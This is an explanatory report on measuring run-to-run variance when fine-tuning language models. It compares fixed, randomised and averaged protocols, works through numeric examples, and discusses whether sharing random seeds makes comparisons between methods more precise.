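# Fixing or varying the random seeds when measuring the variance of fine-tuned language models

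## What varies between fine-tuning runs, and what a reported spread means

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a very large body of text. Fine-tuning uses a smaller dataset and has a narrower aim, such as teaching the model to sort film reviews by sentiment or reason in Greek. Some methods adjust all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Others, such as the widely used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The researcher then scores the model on a test set of questions kept out of the training.

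Fine-tuning a model twice with the same data and settings usually gives two different scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one LoRA setup three times, changing only the random seed, and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. Researchers therefore train several times and report the spread of the scores. What that spread means depends on which parts of the training changed between runs and what the author did with the scores.

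### What a training run draws at random

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, went through 415 papers on the subject and found that the terminology differed from paper to paper. They call each source of random variation a randomness factor, and each state it can take a configuration. One particular shuffle of the data is a configuration of the factor "data order". The factors that matter most for fine-tuning are these:

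| Randomness factor | What differs from run to run | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Starting values of a new output layer or an adapter | The seed in force when the program builds the model |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and which come last | The same seed, unless the data has a seed of its own |
| Dropout | Which units the program switches off at each training step | The same seed |
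| Choice of labelled examples | Which items from a larger pool get labels | A sampling script, often run once, before the study |
| Data split | Which examples go to training, validation and testing | A script, or whoever published the benchmark |
| Hyperparameter search | Which learning rates, batch sizes and so on the search tries, and so which it picks | The search tool's own generator, or the researcher's habits |
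| Hardware and software | The order in which the machine adds and rounds numbers | No seed |

Some initial weights are random even though the pretrained weights are not. A classifier needs a new output layer, which starts from random values. In LoRA, each adapter is a pair of small matrices, and one normally starts with random values and the other with zeros. Training therefore begins from exactly the pretrained model, but the direction of the first steps depends on the random values.

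Varying the data split and the choice of labelled examples changes more than shuffling the training data does. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) splits each dataset 80–20 into training and test parts, picks 1,000 training examples at random, treats only those as labelled, and sets a fifth of them aside for validation. Repeating the split and selection changes both the examples the model learns from and the ones it is scored on.

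Of the 35 fine-tuning papers that Pecher and colleagues sorted by factor, 20 dealt with the random seed and 13 with initial weights, but only four with the data split and none with hardware or software. Yet resampling the data moved scores more than any other source of variation in the five tasks studied in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021), two of which fine-tune the language model BERT. Repeating the hyperparameter search 20 times with everything else fixed produced, on average, about as much variance as changing the initial weights.

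Results also depend on the randomness in pretraining, which includes the initial weights and the data order. Almost everyone who fine-tunes a model starts from the same released copy, which was pretrained only once. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) is a rare study in which researchers could vary the pretraining seed. It reports seven pretraining seeds crossed with fourteen fine-tuning seeds, and attributes 89.9% of the variance in the outcome to the pretraining seed. That share will surely differ for other models and measures, but fine-tuning a single released model would have revealed none of this variance, however many seeds were used.

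### Seeds, and what one seed controls

A computer's random numbers come from a generator, a formula that produces a fixed sequence from a starting number called the seed. A training program typically has several generators, because Python, the numerical library NumPy and the training library PyTorch each keep their own. The widely used Transformers library has a function, described in Hugging Face's *Utilities for Trainer*, that seeds all three.

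So "we varied the seed" usually means that several factors moved together. Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation lists a setting named "seed", with a default of 42, and a second one named "data_seed" for the sampling of the data. If the user leaves the second one empty, it takes the value of the first. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) accordingly describes a fine-tuning seed as acting in two main ways, through the order of the batches and through the initial parameters. (It adds that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models, because each one costs a full training run.)

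Controlling the factors one at a time requires separate random generators or careful reseeding of a shared one. Data order is easy to vary alone by keeping "seed" constant and changing "data_seed". Initial weights and dropout are harder to separate because both draw from PyTorch's global generator. Bouthillier and colleagues seeded that generator once for the weights and again for dropout, saved its state so that an interrupted run could resume correctly, and gave the data pipeline its own seeds. They tested this setup by running each of five seeds per source of variation five times, and found many bugs.

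It is easy to miss that a training seed may not control every source of randomness in a run. Hugging Face's Trainer sets its seed at the start of training, so a script that builds the model earlier may initialise the new layer with numbers the seed doesn't control. Hugging Face therefore tells users with randomly initialised parameters to pass in a function that builds the model instead of a finished model. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, all three training seeds shared one shuffle of the data, and the paper gives this as the reason the training losses were so close together. A reader who assumed that the seeds also varied the data order would have thought the method steadier than the results showed.

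Some factors cannot be controlled separately, even in principle. As Pecher and colleagues point out, nobody can hold the order of the examples fixed while changing which examples there are. Even when factors have separate seeds, their effects do not necessarily add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the loss for models trained from scratch, with five runs in each condition. It was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the seed for initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data seed varied. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Five runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a third, so the shortfall may be due to chance. It may also be due to an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the configuration of another.

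### Why the same seed can give a different result

According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* notes (2026), identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across its releases, across platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU.

The underlying cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right, each sum rounds back to 1000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and for some operations the order in which the threads finish determines the order of the addition. Attention, the central operation of a modern language model, is one of these operations. Three of the four implementations that PyTorch lists are non-deterministic by default in the backward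 pass, the step that computes how to change the weights.

The differences between runs start out tiny but grow, because each training step builds on the last. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites earlier work in which a small amount of instability was enough to produce most of the variance in final loss.

PyTorch has a setting that forces deterministic algorithms, which usually slows training. In its warn-only mode, the faster attention implementations print one warning and then run non-deterministically, so a researcher who skims the log could easily believe the run was reproducible. Even in strict mode, results can be expected to repeat only on the same machine with the same library versions. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different GPU models and different versions of PyTorch, and they could never exactly reproduce a run for one of their tasks, an image-segmentation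 model. They trained it 200 times with every seed fixed and reported the remaining spread as numerical noise. Pecher and colleagues deal with this by using the same library versions and GPUs throughout.

Studies disagree about how much this remaining variation matters compared with the seed. In the rest of this report, "holding a factor fixed" means fixing it as far as possible by setting seeds and using the same machine.

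### The spread of single runs and the uncertainty of an average

The number after a "±" in a results table can be a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard deviation measures how far single runs scatter around their average, and the standard error measures how uncertain that average is. For k independent runs with standard deviation σ, the standard error is σ/√k.

The three Greek scores have an average of 73.8 and a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Their standard error is 4.4/√3, or about 2.5. With 25 runs and the same scatter, the standard deviation would still be about 4.4, but the standard error would fall to 0.9. More runs improve the estimate of the average without making the next run more predictable. The standard deviation is therefore the relevant figure for someone who will train the model once and deploy it, and the standard error for someone who wants to know how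 good the recipe is on average. If a table prints "73.8 ± 2.5" without labelling the 2.5 as a standard error, someone planning a single run may expect far too little variation.

A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation of 4.4 points runs from about 2.3 to 28 points. The normality assumption looks doubtful here, since two scores are near 76 and one is far below. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that occasional training failures are a more likely explanation than symmetric scatter.

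The formula also assumes that the runs independently sample every source of variation the author wants to generalise over. Runs that share one data split or one set of initial weights don't meet this condition, however many there are.

### Variation between models and evaluation noise

The differences so far have been between trained models, but a single model with frozen weights can also get different scores. This evaluation noise has two sources.

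The finite test set is one source of variation. If a model has an 80% chance of answering any question of a certain kind correctly, and the test contains 1,000 independent questions, the choice of questions alone gives its score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. With 250 questions, the standard deviation doubles to about 2.5 points. Bouthillier and colleagues compared this simple binomial model with the spread from resampling the data in three classification tasks and found a good match. When errors come in clusters, the true spread is wider.

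The other source is sampling in the answers. Many language models pick each word partly at random, so repeating the same test can change the score. Suppose a model's result never changes on 800 of 1,000 questions, and it has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 200. Its score then has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across repeated tests. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, removes this variation.

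The Greek study used greedy decoding and the same 1,000 questions for all three models, so the gap between 68.7 and 76.4 came from training. The study reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points for a test of this kind. If that is the usual 95% interval, the standard deviation is about 1.7, which is the figure to compare with 4.4. Using the same test set does not remove the noise completely, though. Two models that would score equally well on an unlimited set of questions will still get different questions wrong, so their scores on any particular thousand will differ.

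### Three questions, three protocols

People measure variance for different reasons. Some want to know how much one factor matters, for instance whether choosing the labelled examples carefully is worth the trouble, and they need the size of a spread. Others want to know how well a training method does on average, which calls for a mean with a standard error. The most common reason is to find out whether method A beats method B, which calls for the difference between them and its uncertainty.

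The spread across runs, the uncertainty of a method's average and the uncertainty of the difference between two methods can be very different. For example, method A might score 70, 74 and 78 under three shuffles of the data, while method B scores 71, 75 and 79 under the same three. Data order matters a great deal here, with a standard deviation of 4 points for each method, and each average has a standard error of 2.3 points. But B is exactly one point ahead every time. This is visible only when both methods use the same seeds and their scores are compared pair by pair. These six runs can't show whether B would keep its lead with another data split or other initial weights.

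All of this concerns training methods. When someone compares two finished models, such as two that a company sells access to, the models can't be retrained. Bouthillier and colleagues note that the test data is then the only source of variation left.

Researchers use three main protocols to measure the spread between training runs. The fixed protocol varies one factor while all others stay at a single configuration. The fully randomised protocol randomly draws a new value for every factor in each run. The repeated fixed protocol applies the fixed protocol at many configurations of the other factors and averages the results.

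Pecher and colleagues found that studies of particular factors most often use the fixed protocol. It shows what a factor does in one setting, and with shared seeds it can compare two methods in that setting with little compute. The fully randomised protocol suits questions about average performance, and comparisons that should hold beyond one lucky or unlucky split. The repeated fixed protocol is best for measuring how much a factor matters in general, but it requires many training runs. Pecher and colleagues ran 10 configurations of the factor under study at each of 100 configurations of the others, which took 1,000 training runs for each factor they examined in a fine-tuned model.

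## What each protocol measures, worked through with numbers

Three researchers could study data order in the same model, each with a different protocol, report spreads of 0, 2.67 and 4.69 points, and all be correct, because each protocol estimates a different quantity. Splitting a score into parts helps show what each protocol estimates.

### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose only two factors change between fine-tuning runs: the order of the data (A) and the choice of labelled examples (B). The score with order i and sample j is then

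score = m + Aᵢ + Bⱼ + Iᵢⱼ + e

Here m is the average score over all orders and samples. Aᵢ is the gap between m and the average score of order i across all samples, and Bⱼ is the same for sample j. Iᵢⱼ is the interaction, the amount that pairing order i with sample j adds or subtracts beyond those two effects. The last term, e, is the noise that remains when everything controllable is held fixed, for example from rounding on a GPU.

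The effects average to zero by definition, and so does the interaction, both across the samples for any one order and across the orders for any one sample. If the researcher draws orders and samples independently of each other, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

V(total) = V(A) + V(B) + V(AB) + V(e)

*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) uses the same decomposition, with test sentences and regularisation settings as the two factors. The residual term contains both the interaction between these factors and the noise, which cannot be separated with only one score per combination.

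The fully randomised protocol moves everything, so it estimates V(total) whichever factor the researcher has in mind. The fixed protocol holds one sample j, which makes m and Bⱼ constants. Only the spread of Aᵢ + Iᵢⱼ + e is left:

V(fixed at j) = V(A) + Vⱼ(I) + 2 Covⱼ(A, I) + V(e)

The subscript means "across orders, within sample j". This conditional variance differs from sample to sample because the two middle terms do. The covariance is positive where the interaction reinforces the orders' own effects and negative where it works against them.

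Averaging over all samples removes the covariance, because each order's interactions average to zero across samples. Vⱼ(I) averages to V(AB). The repeated fixed protocol therefore estimates

V(repeated fixed) = V(A) + V(AB) + V(e)

### Nine runs in a grid

The following made-up scores come from three data samples, each trained in three orders, with no noise.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average | Standard deviation |
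|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Sample 2 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 84 | 2 |
| Sample 3 | 94 | 88 | 82 | 88 | 6 |

The three standard deviations average 2.67. The overall mean is 84, and the squared distances of the nine scores from it add up to 176. Dividing by 8 gives a variance of 22 and an overall standard deviation of 4.69. (These figures use the usual divisor for a sample, one less than the number of scores.)

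A researcher who fixed sample 1 would report that data order makes no difference. Fixing sample 3 instead would give a spread of 6 points from order alone, which is more than the spread when order and sample both vary. The choice of divisor doesn't explain this, because dividing by the full number of scores still gives a larger spread for sample 3 (4.90) than for the whole grid (4.42).

The covariance term explains this. Order 1 averages 85.33 across the samples and order 3 averages 82.67, so their own effects are +1.33 and −1.33, and order 2's is zero. In sample 1 the interactions are −1.33, 0 and +1.33, which cancel the own effects exactly. In sample 3 they are +4.67, 0 and −4.67, with the same signs as the own effects, so order 1 scores 6 points above that sample's average and order 3 scores 6 points below it.

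So a spread measured at one configuration is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the overall spread. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* used three training seeds with the same data shuffle and calls its standard deviations "a meaningful lower bound on full seed variance", on the grounds that randomising the shuffle would, if anything, widen them. That is true on average over many shuffles, since V(A) + V(AB) + V(e) is the total minus V(B), but it may not be true of the one shuffle the study used. In the grid, the spread is 6 when sample 3 is fixed and falls to 4.69 when the sample varies too.

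Real fine-tuning runs behave this way too. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* compared seven pretrained models across fourteen data orders. The gap between the best and worst accuracy was 0.032 for one model and 0.214 for another. The more sensitive model's lowest, median and highest scores were 0.093, 0.129 and 0.308, which imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 or more. A second experiment used 43 randomly chosen pretrained models with ten fine-tuning seeds each. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pretrained models and 0.021 within them, or about 0.042 for both together. Varying the data order in the one sensitive model therefore produced more spread than varying both the pretrained model and the fine-tuning seed across the random set.

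In the second experiment, pretraining's share of the variance was 73.6% among the 43 random models, compared with 89.9% among the seven hand-picked ones. The researchers had chosen those seven to range from very good to very bad, which inflated the differences between them. A variance component depends on the population of configurations, so hand-picking them can change it considerably.

When Pecher and colleagues gave models labelled examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning them, the fixed protocol produced both overestimates and underestimates. For Flan-T5, it put the spread from example order at 3.01 points, more than the overall spread of 2.24. For Zephyr-7B, it put the spread from the data split at 0.40 points, compared with 0.66 when averaged over many configurations and an overall spread of 1.04.

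### What full randomisation and averaging include

Full randomisation gives 4.69 for data order in the grid, and would give the same figure for the choice of sample. This correctly measures the overall spread, but it overstates the effect of data order by V(B). When Pecher and colleagues applied full randomisation to four factors in Zephyr-7B, it gave spreads between 1.05 and 1.19, while the averaged protocol gave spreads between 0.46 and 0.86. Anyone who read the randomised figures as the effects of separate factors would conclude that all four matter about equally.

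The averaged figure for data order excludes V(B) but includes the whole interaction. In the grid, the total of 176 splits into 96 (55%) for the samples' own effects, 10.67 (6%) for the orders' own effects and 69.33 (39%) for the interaction. Most of the averaged figure is therefore interaction.

Whether the interaction should count towards data order is debatable. For this reason, sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's inputs contribute to the variance of its output, has two measures. The first-order index counts only a factor's own effect, V(A)/V(total), and the total-order index adds the interactions. Data order has a first-order index of 6% and a total-order index of 45%. With more than two factors, the total-order index sums every component that involves the factor, as *Variance-based sensitivity analysis and orthogonal approximations for stochastic models* (2013) explains.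 *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) relates both indices to crossed random effects, the statistical term for a design like the grid.

Total-order indices can add up to more than 100% because the interaction between factors counts towards each of them. The choice of sample has an index of 94%, and the two factors' indices add up to 139%. This is one reason Bouthillier and colleagues warn that adding up the variances from changing one source at a time does not give the total variance. The same double counting could explain why the two seeds' separate variances did not add up in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, although each was measured with a single configuration of the other seed.

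*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) describes the first-order index as the expected reduction in total variance from fixing the factor. This is an average over the factor's possible values, so fixing the factor at one particular value can still increase the variance. For example, fixing order 1 in the grid and varying the sample gives 80, 82 and 94, with a standard deviation of 7.57.

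### When "the same order" means little

The split between own effect and interaction assumes that order 1 means the same thing in every row. Because each sample contains different examples, order 1 is the same only as a list of positions: the 40th example goes first, the 7th goes second, and so on. There is little reason to expect a list that works well for one sample to work well for another.

The split between data order's own share of the variance and the interaction's share depends on how the orders are labelled. Suppose relabelling reversed sample 3's scores to 82, 88 and 94. Its standard deviation would still be 6, the average 2.67 and the overall spread 4.69. But data order's own share would rise from 6% to 24% and the interaction's share would fall from 39% to 21%, leaving their sum at 45%. When the labels are arbitrary, V(A) is therefore meaningful only as part of the sum V(A) +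 V(AB).

The effect of initial weights may often depend on the data order, and vice versa. *Pretraining Representation Lottery* pretrained a model for each of the 100 combinations of ten sets of initial weights and ten data orders, then fine-tuned them all. If some initial weights were simply better than others, those that scored well with their original data order should also have scored well with the other nine. The correlation between the two was −0.12. The equivalent correlation for data orders, tried with other initial weights, was 0.02. Some of this apparent interaction may be noise, because each combination had only one pretraining run, but there is no sign that any set of initial weights does well across all data orders.

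The seed can matter even when its average effect across hyperparameters is small. In *DECoVaC*, Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers 9,000 times and estimated standard deviations in accuracy of 0.6 points for the seed, 4.2 for the hyperparameters and 2.1 for the residual. Their statistical model has no term for an interaction between seed and hyperparameters, so a seed that helps at one learning rate and hurts at another would add almost nothing to the 0.6.

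### Averaging standard deviations or variances

The formula for the repeated fixed protocol averages variances, but Pecher and colleagues average standard deviations. The variances in the rows of the grid are 0, 4 and 36, which average 13.33, and the square root of that is 3.65. The rows' standard deviations are 0, 2 and 6, which average 2.67. An average of standard deviations can never exceed the square root of the average variance, and it falls further below it the more the standard deviations differ between configurations. So the contributed standard deviation is somewhat smaller than the decomposition implies, and the gap is widest where interactions are strong.

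The gap between the combined and overall standard deviations can be small in practice. For the effect of order in Flan-T5, Pecher and colleagues report a contributed standard deviation of 0.87 and a mitigated one (the spread of the averages across configurations, which is 4 in the grid) of 1.93. The square root of the sum of their squares is 2.12, and the standard deviation over all 1,000 runs of that experiment was 2.15.

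Owen's method compares pairs of runs that share some inputs and draw the others independently. Half the average squared difference within such pairs is an unbiased estimate of V(A) + V(AB) + V(e), so two runs per configuration are enough if there are many configurations. Adding orders to a single row of the grid, however many, gives no information about how the other samples behave.

### Comparing two methods with ten runs

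The choice of protocol matters more when a researcher compares two methods. Suppose someone can afford five training runs of each. A "configuration" here means one joint state of everything the fixed protocol would hold constant, such as the data split and the choice of labelled examples. The variances, in squared percentage points, are as follows:

- 4 for the effect of the configuration on both methods alike. Some splits are easier than others.
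- 0.5 for each method's own response to the configuration, which is independent of the other method's. This is an interaction between method and configuration.
- 0.25 for the noise of single runs within a configuration.

In this example, all the effects are independent and normally distributed, and the variances are the same for both methods. The researcher wants to know which method is better on average over configurations. In a z-test at the 5% level, a difference is statistically significant when its size exceeds 1.96 times its standard error.

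| How the ten runs get their configurations | Reported standard error | True standard error | Finds a difference when there is none | Finds a true difference of 2 points, with the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration for all ten runs | 0.32 | 1.05 | 55% | 91% |
| One configuration per method | 0.32 | 3.02 | 84% | 68% |
| A new configuration for every run | 1.38 | 1.38 | 5% | 31% |
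| Five configurations, each used once by both methods | 0.55 | 0.55 | 5% | 95% |

When all ten runs use one configuration, subtracting one method's average from the other's removes the common effect. It doesn't remove each method's own response to the configuration, and averaging can't reduce that response because it is the same in all five of the method's runs. The true variance of the difference is 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.25/5 = 1.1, for a standard error of 1.05. But the five runs of each method differ only by run noise, so the researcher calculates a variance of 2 × 0.25/5 = 0.1 and a standard error of 0.32. In the z-test, any difference above 0.62 points then counts as significant. If the methods are equally good on average, the observed difference exceeds 0.62 points about 55% of the time.

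A t-test, which estimates the noise from the runs instead of assuming it is known, still gives a false alarm about half the time. More runs raise that rate, to 85% with 50 runs per method, because the reported standard error falls from 0.32 to 0.10 while the true one falls only to 1.00. The extra runs measure the difference in this one configuration more precisely. For a researcher who cares only about that configuration, the reported standard error is correct and the test is sound, but the test does not support conclusions about other configurations.

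Giving each method its own single configuration is even worse, as when a researcher runs the new method on one data split and copies the older method's score from a paper that used another. The common effect no longer cancels, so the true variance is 2 × 4.5 + 0.1 = 9.1. The test gives a false alarm 84% of the time. When one method really is 2 points better, the test identifies the worse method as better in 19% of cases.

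Independent full randomisation gives a valid but large standard error. Each run includes all three kinds of variation, with a total variance of 4.75, so the variance of the difference is 2 × 4.75/5 = 1.9. An observed difference must reach 2.7 points to be significant, and the test misses a true difference of 2 points more than two times in three.

When both methods use the same five configurations, the effect they share cancels within each pair, and averaging over the five pairs reduces the remaining variance. Each paired difference has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, so the average of five has a variance of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.55. To reach the same precision with independent configurations, the researcher would need 32 runs of each method instead of five.

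The table slightly overstates the power of the paired and independent designs, because a z-test assumes known variances. A researcher with five paired differences has to estimate their spread from the data. Sharing configurations still helps when a t-test accounts for this: the paired test detects a true difference of 2 points a little under 80% of the time, compared with about 25% for the test on independent runs.

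The 55% false alarm rate depends heavily on the assumed variance of 0.5 in each method's own response to the configuration. If that variance were zero, so that every configuration helped or hurt both methods equally, a single fixed configuration would give the correct standard error of 0.32 and would be the best of the four designs. With a variance of 0.05, a tenth of the assumed value, the rate is already 17%. A researcher who runs only one configuration can't tell which case applies, because a difference in how the methods respond to it looks exactly like a real difference between them. Bouthillier and colleagues simulate the same problem by drawing a random bias that all of a method's runs share, then drawing the individual runs around it.

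Sharing configurations relies on the effect common to both methods, which here accounts for 4 of the 4.75 in variance. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that sharing helps only if the two methods' scores tend to rise and fall together. A shared data split will often have that effect, but a shared seed for the initial weights may not. For instance, two LoRA adapters of different sizes start from matrices of different shapes, and the same seed fills them with numbers that have no useful correspondence. If none of the configuration effect were common, and each method had its own configuration variance of 4.5, five shared configurations would give a standard error of 1.38, the same as independent ones.

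## The case for holding the other sources fixed

Like any controlled experiment, the fixed protocol changes one thing between training runs and keeps the rest the same, so that a change in the result can have only one cause. If two runs differ only in the order of their labelled examples, the order explains a three-point gap in their scores, apart from rounding noise, but if the examples and the initial weights differ too, any of the three could explain it.

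Pecher and colleagues call holding the other factors fixed the most common strategy for studying a randomness factor. However, they cite 11 papers that did this and 16 that let the other factors vary without control. They also cite six that changed several factors together and separated the effects afterwards, and two that repeated the fixed protocol at several configurations. They describe uncontrolled variation as typical of the early papers, so "most common" probably refers to newer work.

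### One factor at a time

*A Closer Look at Few-Shot Crosslingual Transfer* shows what the design can do. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on plenty of English data, then trained it further on a tiny "bucket" of examples in another language. The smallest buckets held one example per class, so four Spanish news articles or five German product reviews.

For each of these tasks, they ran one experiment that kept the seed fixed and trained on 40 different buckets, and another that kept the bucket fixed and used 40 different seeds. Changing the seed moved accuracy by one or two points, while changing the bucket moved it by up to about 6 points for the German reviews and 10 for the Spanish news. If both had changed in every run, the scores would have been just as scattered, but they would not have shown which factor was responsible.

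The comparison rests on one seed and one bucket, and a different bucket might have been more sensitive to the seed. The gap between the two factors is probably too wide for this to reverse their ranking, but it could change the ratio substantially.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that an unlucky bucket could hide the strengths of a promising method, so they published their buckets and proposed that everyone compare methods on the same ones. Each of their later experiments used 40 buckets with one fixed seed. They gave limited computing resources as a reason for not varying the seed as well, and encouraged others to report both factors.

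### Exact reruns

Holding everything fixed, including the factor under study, is a useful test of the code. The run should then repeat exactly, and if it doesn't, there is a bug or an uncontrolled source of randomness. Bouthillier and colleagues found many of their bugs this way. In a fully randomised study, the same bugs would have gone unnoticed because they would only have made the spread a little wider or narrower.

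Exact reruns also make it possible to check that a harmless change to the code really is harmless. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, a paper on how to pay entrants in open research contests, trained a small language model from scratch in five-minute runs. They then renamed one variable in the training code, which changes nothing in the computation, and compared 20 runs of the new code with 20 fresh runs of the old. The renamed version "won" 8 of the 20 comparisons. With the same seeds and fully deterministic training, all 20 would have been exact ties, and anything else would have pointed to a mistake. (A time limit can spoil such a test, because a slower run completes fewer training steps. One of their other runs managed 19 steps instead of 20.)

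The evaluation can be held fixed too. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) scored six trained models with greedy decoding, byte-identical test files and one frozen copy of the evaluation code, whose hash was checked. A difference between two of the models therefore can't come from an edited test script.

Exact repetition is hard to demonstrate statistically when the runs are noisy. Boquet and colleagues ran every combination of model, optimiser, seed and hyperparameters ten times, found no significant differences between their groups of reruns, and concluded that the results were stable. But their 95% intervals for those differences extend about five percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a difference of several points. Comparing the weights or losses of just two runs digit by digit is a much stricter check.

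### When there are only a few runs

Limited compute is the practical reason for fixing most factors. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports fine-tuning a model five times per task, citing limited computational resources. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* uses three seeds for the main results with its 7-billion-parameter models but only one with its 13-billion-parameter models, also because of limited compute.

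Studying several factors together quickly takes too many runs. In an example from Pecher and colleagues, trying every combination of three factors with five configurations each requires 125. Someone with enough compute for only ten runs has to choose a narrower question. If that question is which of two methods is better, the best use of them may be to test both methods with the same five seeds.

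### The arithmetic of shared seeds

Suppose a researcher trains two methods on n seeds each. Let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the two methods' scores, and ρ the correlation between their scores when they use the same seed. The variance of the difference between the two averages is

independent seeds: (σ₁² + σ₀²)/n

shared seeds: (σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n

The product ρσ₁σ₀ is the covariance, which measures how much the two methods' scores rise and fall together. Sharing seeds makes the comparison more precise if the covariance is positive and less precise if it is negative. If it is zero, sharing makes no difference.

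When the two standard deviations are equal, independent seeds need 1/(1 − ρ) times as many runs as shared ones for the same precision, which is twice as many at a correlation of ρ = 0.5 and ten times as many at 0.9. In the comparison of two methods above, the correlation was 4/4.75, or 0.84, so five shared configurations were as precise as 32 independent ones.

Sharma tested the idea in an economic simulator, where a learning algorithm sets government taxes for 100 households. He compared policies with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds for each of three government objectives. The correlations between the paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and five of the six were above 0.9.

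Sharma then calculated confidence intervals from the same 44 runs with and without the pairing. For an objective that combined output with equality, three of the four outcomes had an interval that excluded zero only when he used the pairs. Wealth inequality, for instance, fell by 0.039 on the Gini scale, with a paired interval of −0.052 to −0.027 and an unpaired interval of −0.097 to 0.018. The paired interval for income inequality only just excluded zero. For output per person, both intervals included zero, but the paired one was a tenth as wide.

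He suggests that the seed determines which of a few broad tax regimes the algorithm settles into, and that adding a basic income only adjusts the details within that regime. In line with this, the average output of two policies trained on the same seed typically differed by less than 15% of the variation between seeds. These results don't establish whether seeds play a similar role in fine-tuning.

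### Do fine-tuning methods rise and fall together?

To answer it, someone has to train two methods on the same seeds and publish the score of every run. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* reports such scores for two methods on three seeds and eight benchmarks. The two methods' scores are negatively correlated across seeds on seven of the eight benchmarks. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the seed that gave one method its best score gave the other its worst. The methods' average scores on BLINK differ by 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.44 points if one treats the runs as independent and 0.62 if one pairs them by seed.

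This is weak evidence against sharing. With three seeds and no true correlation, the estimated correlation is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the eight benchmarks all test the same six models, so their results are not independent. Still, sharing had no apparent benefit, even though the two methods train an extra layer with the same number of weights, which might have been expected to favour it.

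Zanolini and Le's data allow a better check, although their models were trained from scratch. They used the same ten seeds for four training recipes: the original, one with half the batch size, one with half the depth, and one with both changes. Their standard deviations and intervals imply that the original recipe's results have a correlation of about −0.4 with those of the half-batch recipe and about +0.3 with those of the half-depth recipe. With ten seeds, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

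They also estimated the interaction between the two changes. With shared seeds, the standard error of that estimate was 37.2 thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Independent runs with the same standard deviations would have given 39.8, so sharing seeds reduced the standard error very little.

The result is similar for the image models of Boquet and colleagues. All three models used the same ten seeds, and the statistical analysis gives each seed one effect shared by all three models. The variance of that effect therefore estimates the covariance that pairing would remove. It is about 7% of the variance that remains after accounting for the hyperparameters, so pairing on the seed would have reduced the standard error by only about 3%.

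In the two 2026 studies, the seeds controlled the initial weights but not the data order, so we can infer little from these correlations about sharing data. Zhao and colleagues note that some examples are harder than others, so some buckets contain more information and should be more useful to any method. Sharing data therefore probably helps more than sharing initial weights, but we would have to measure the correlations to know.

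### What pairing costs

Sharing seeds needs no extra compute, but analysing the results in pairs has a statistical drawback that the formula leaves out. The researcher has to estimate the spread from n differences instead of 2n separate scores. This estimate is less precise, so the confidence interval has to be wider for the same standard error.

With three seeds per method, pairing raises the multiplier on the standard error from 2.78 to 4.30. If the two methods have equal spreads, pairing narrows the interval only when the correlation is above about 0.58. The threshold is about 0.31 with five seeds and 0.14 with ten. Zanolini and Le had this problem when they first estimated their interaction with three shared seeds. Their estimate was 94 with a standard error of 67, and the 95% interval ran from −192 to 381.

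Large effects can be detected without pairing runs by seed. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* compares two training recipes, each run with the same three seeds, but uses Welch's t-test, which treats the two groups as independent. The gap between the groups was 7 to 12 times the standard deviation between seeds, depending on the measure, and the test gave p-values of 0.003 to 0.008.

Matching still helped with the number of GPUs. In each group of three runs, one used four GPUs and the others used two. If the number of GPUs affects both recipes equally, it adds to the spread within each group but cancels out of the difference between the averages.

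### Resampling seeds and test questions together

A comparison can also pair the test questions. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a project that pretrained BERT many times with different seeds, introduced the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose. The method accounts for uncertainty from the pretraining seed, the fine-tuning seed and the finite test set together. A bootstrap repeatedly samples the collected results with replacement, so some results appear more than once in a sample and others not at all. The variation between samples is used to estimate the uncertainty.

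The calculation compares two methods using a table of results for each, with one row per seed and one column per test question. In each round, the program draws a set of rows and a set of columns, averages the cells where they meet in each table, and subtracts one average from the other. After about a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval.

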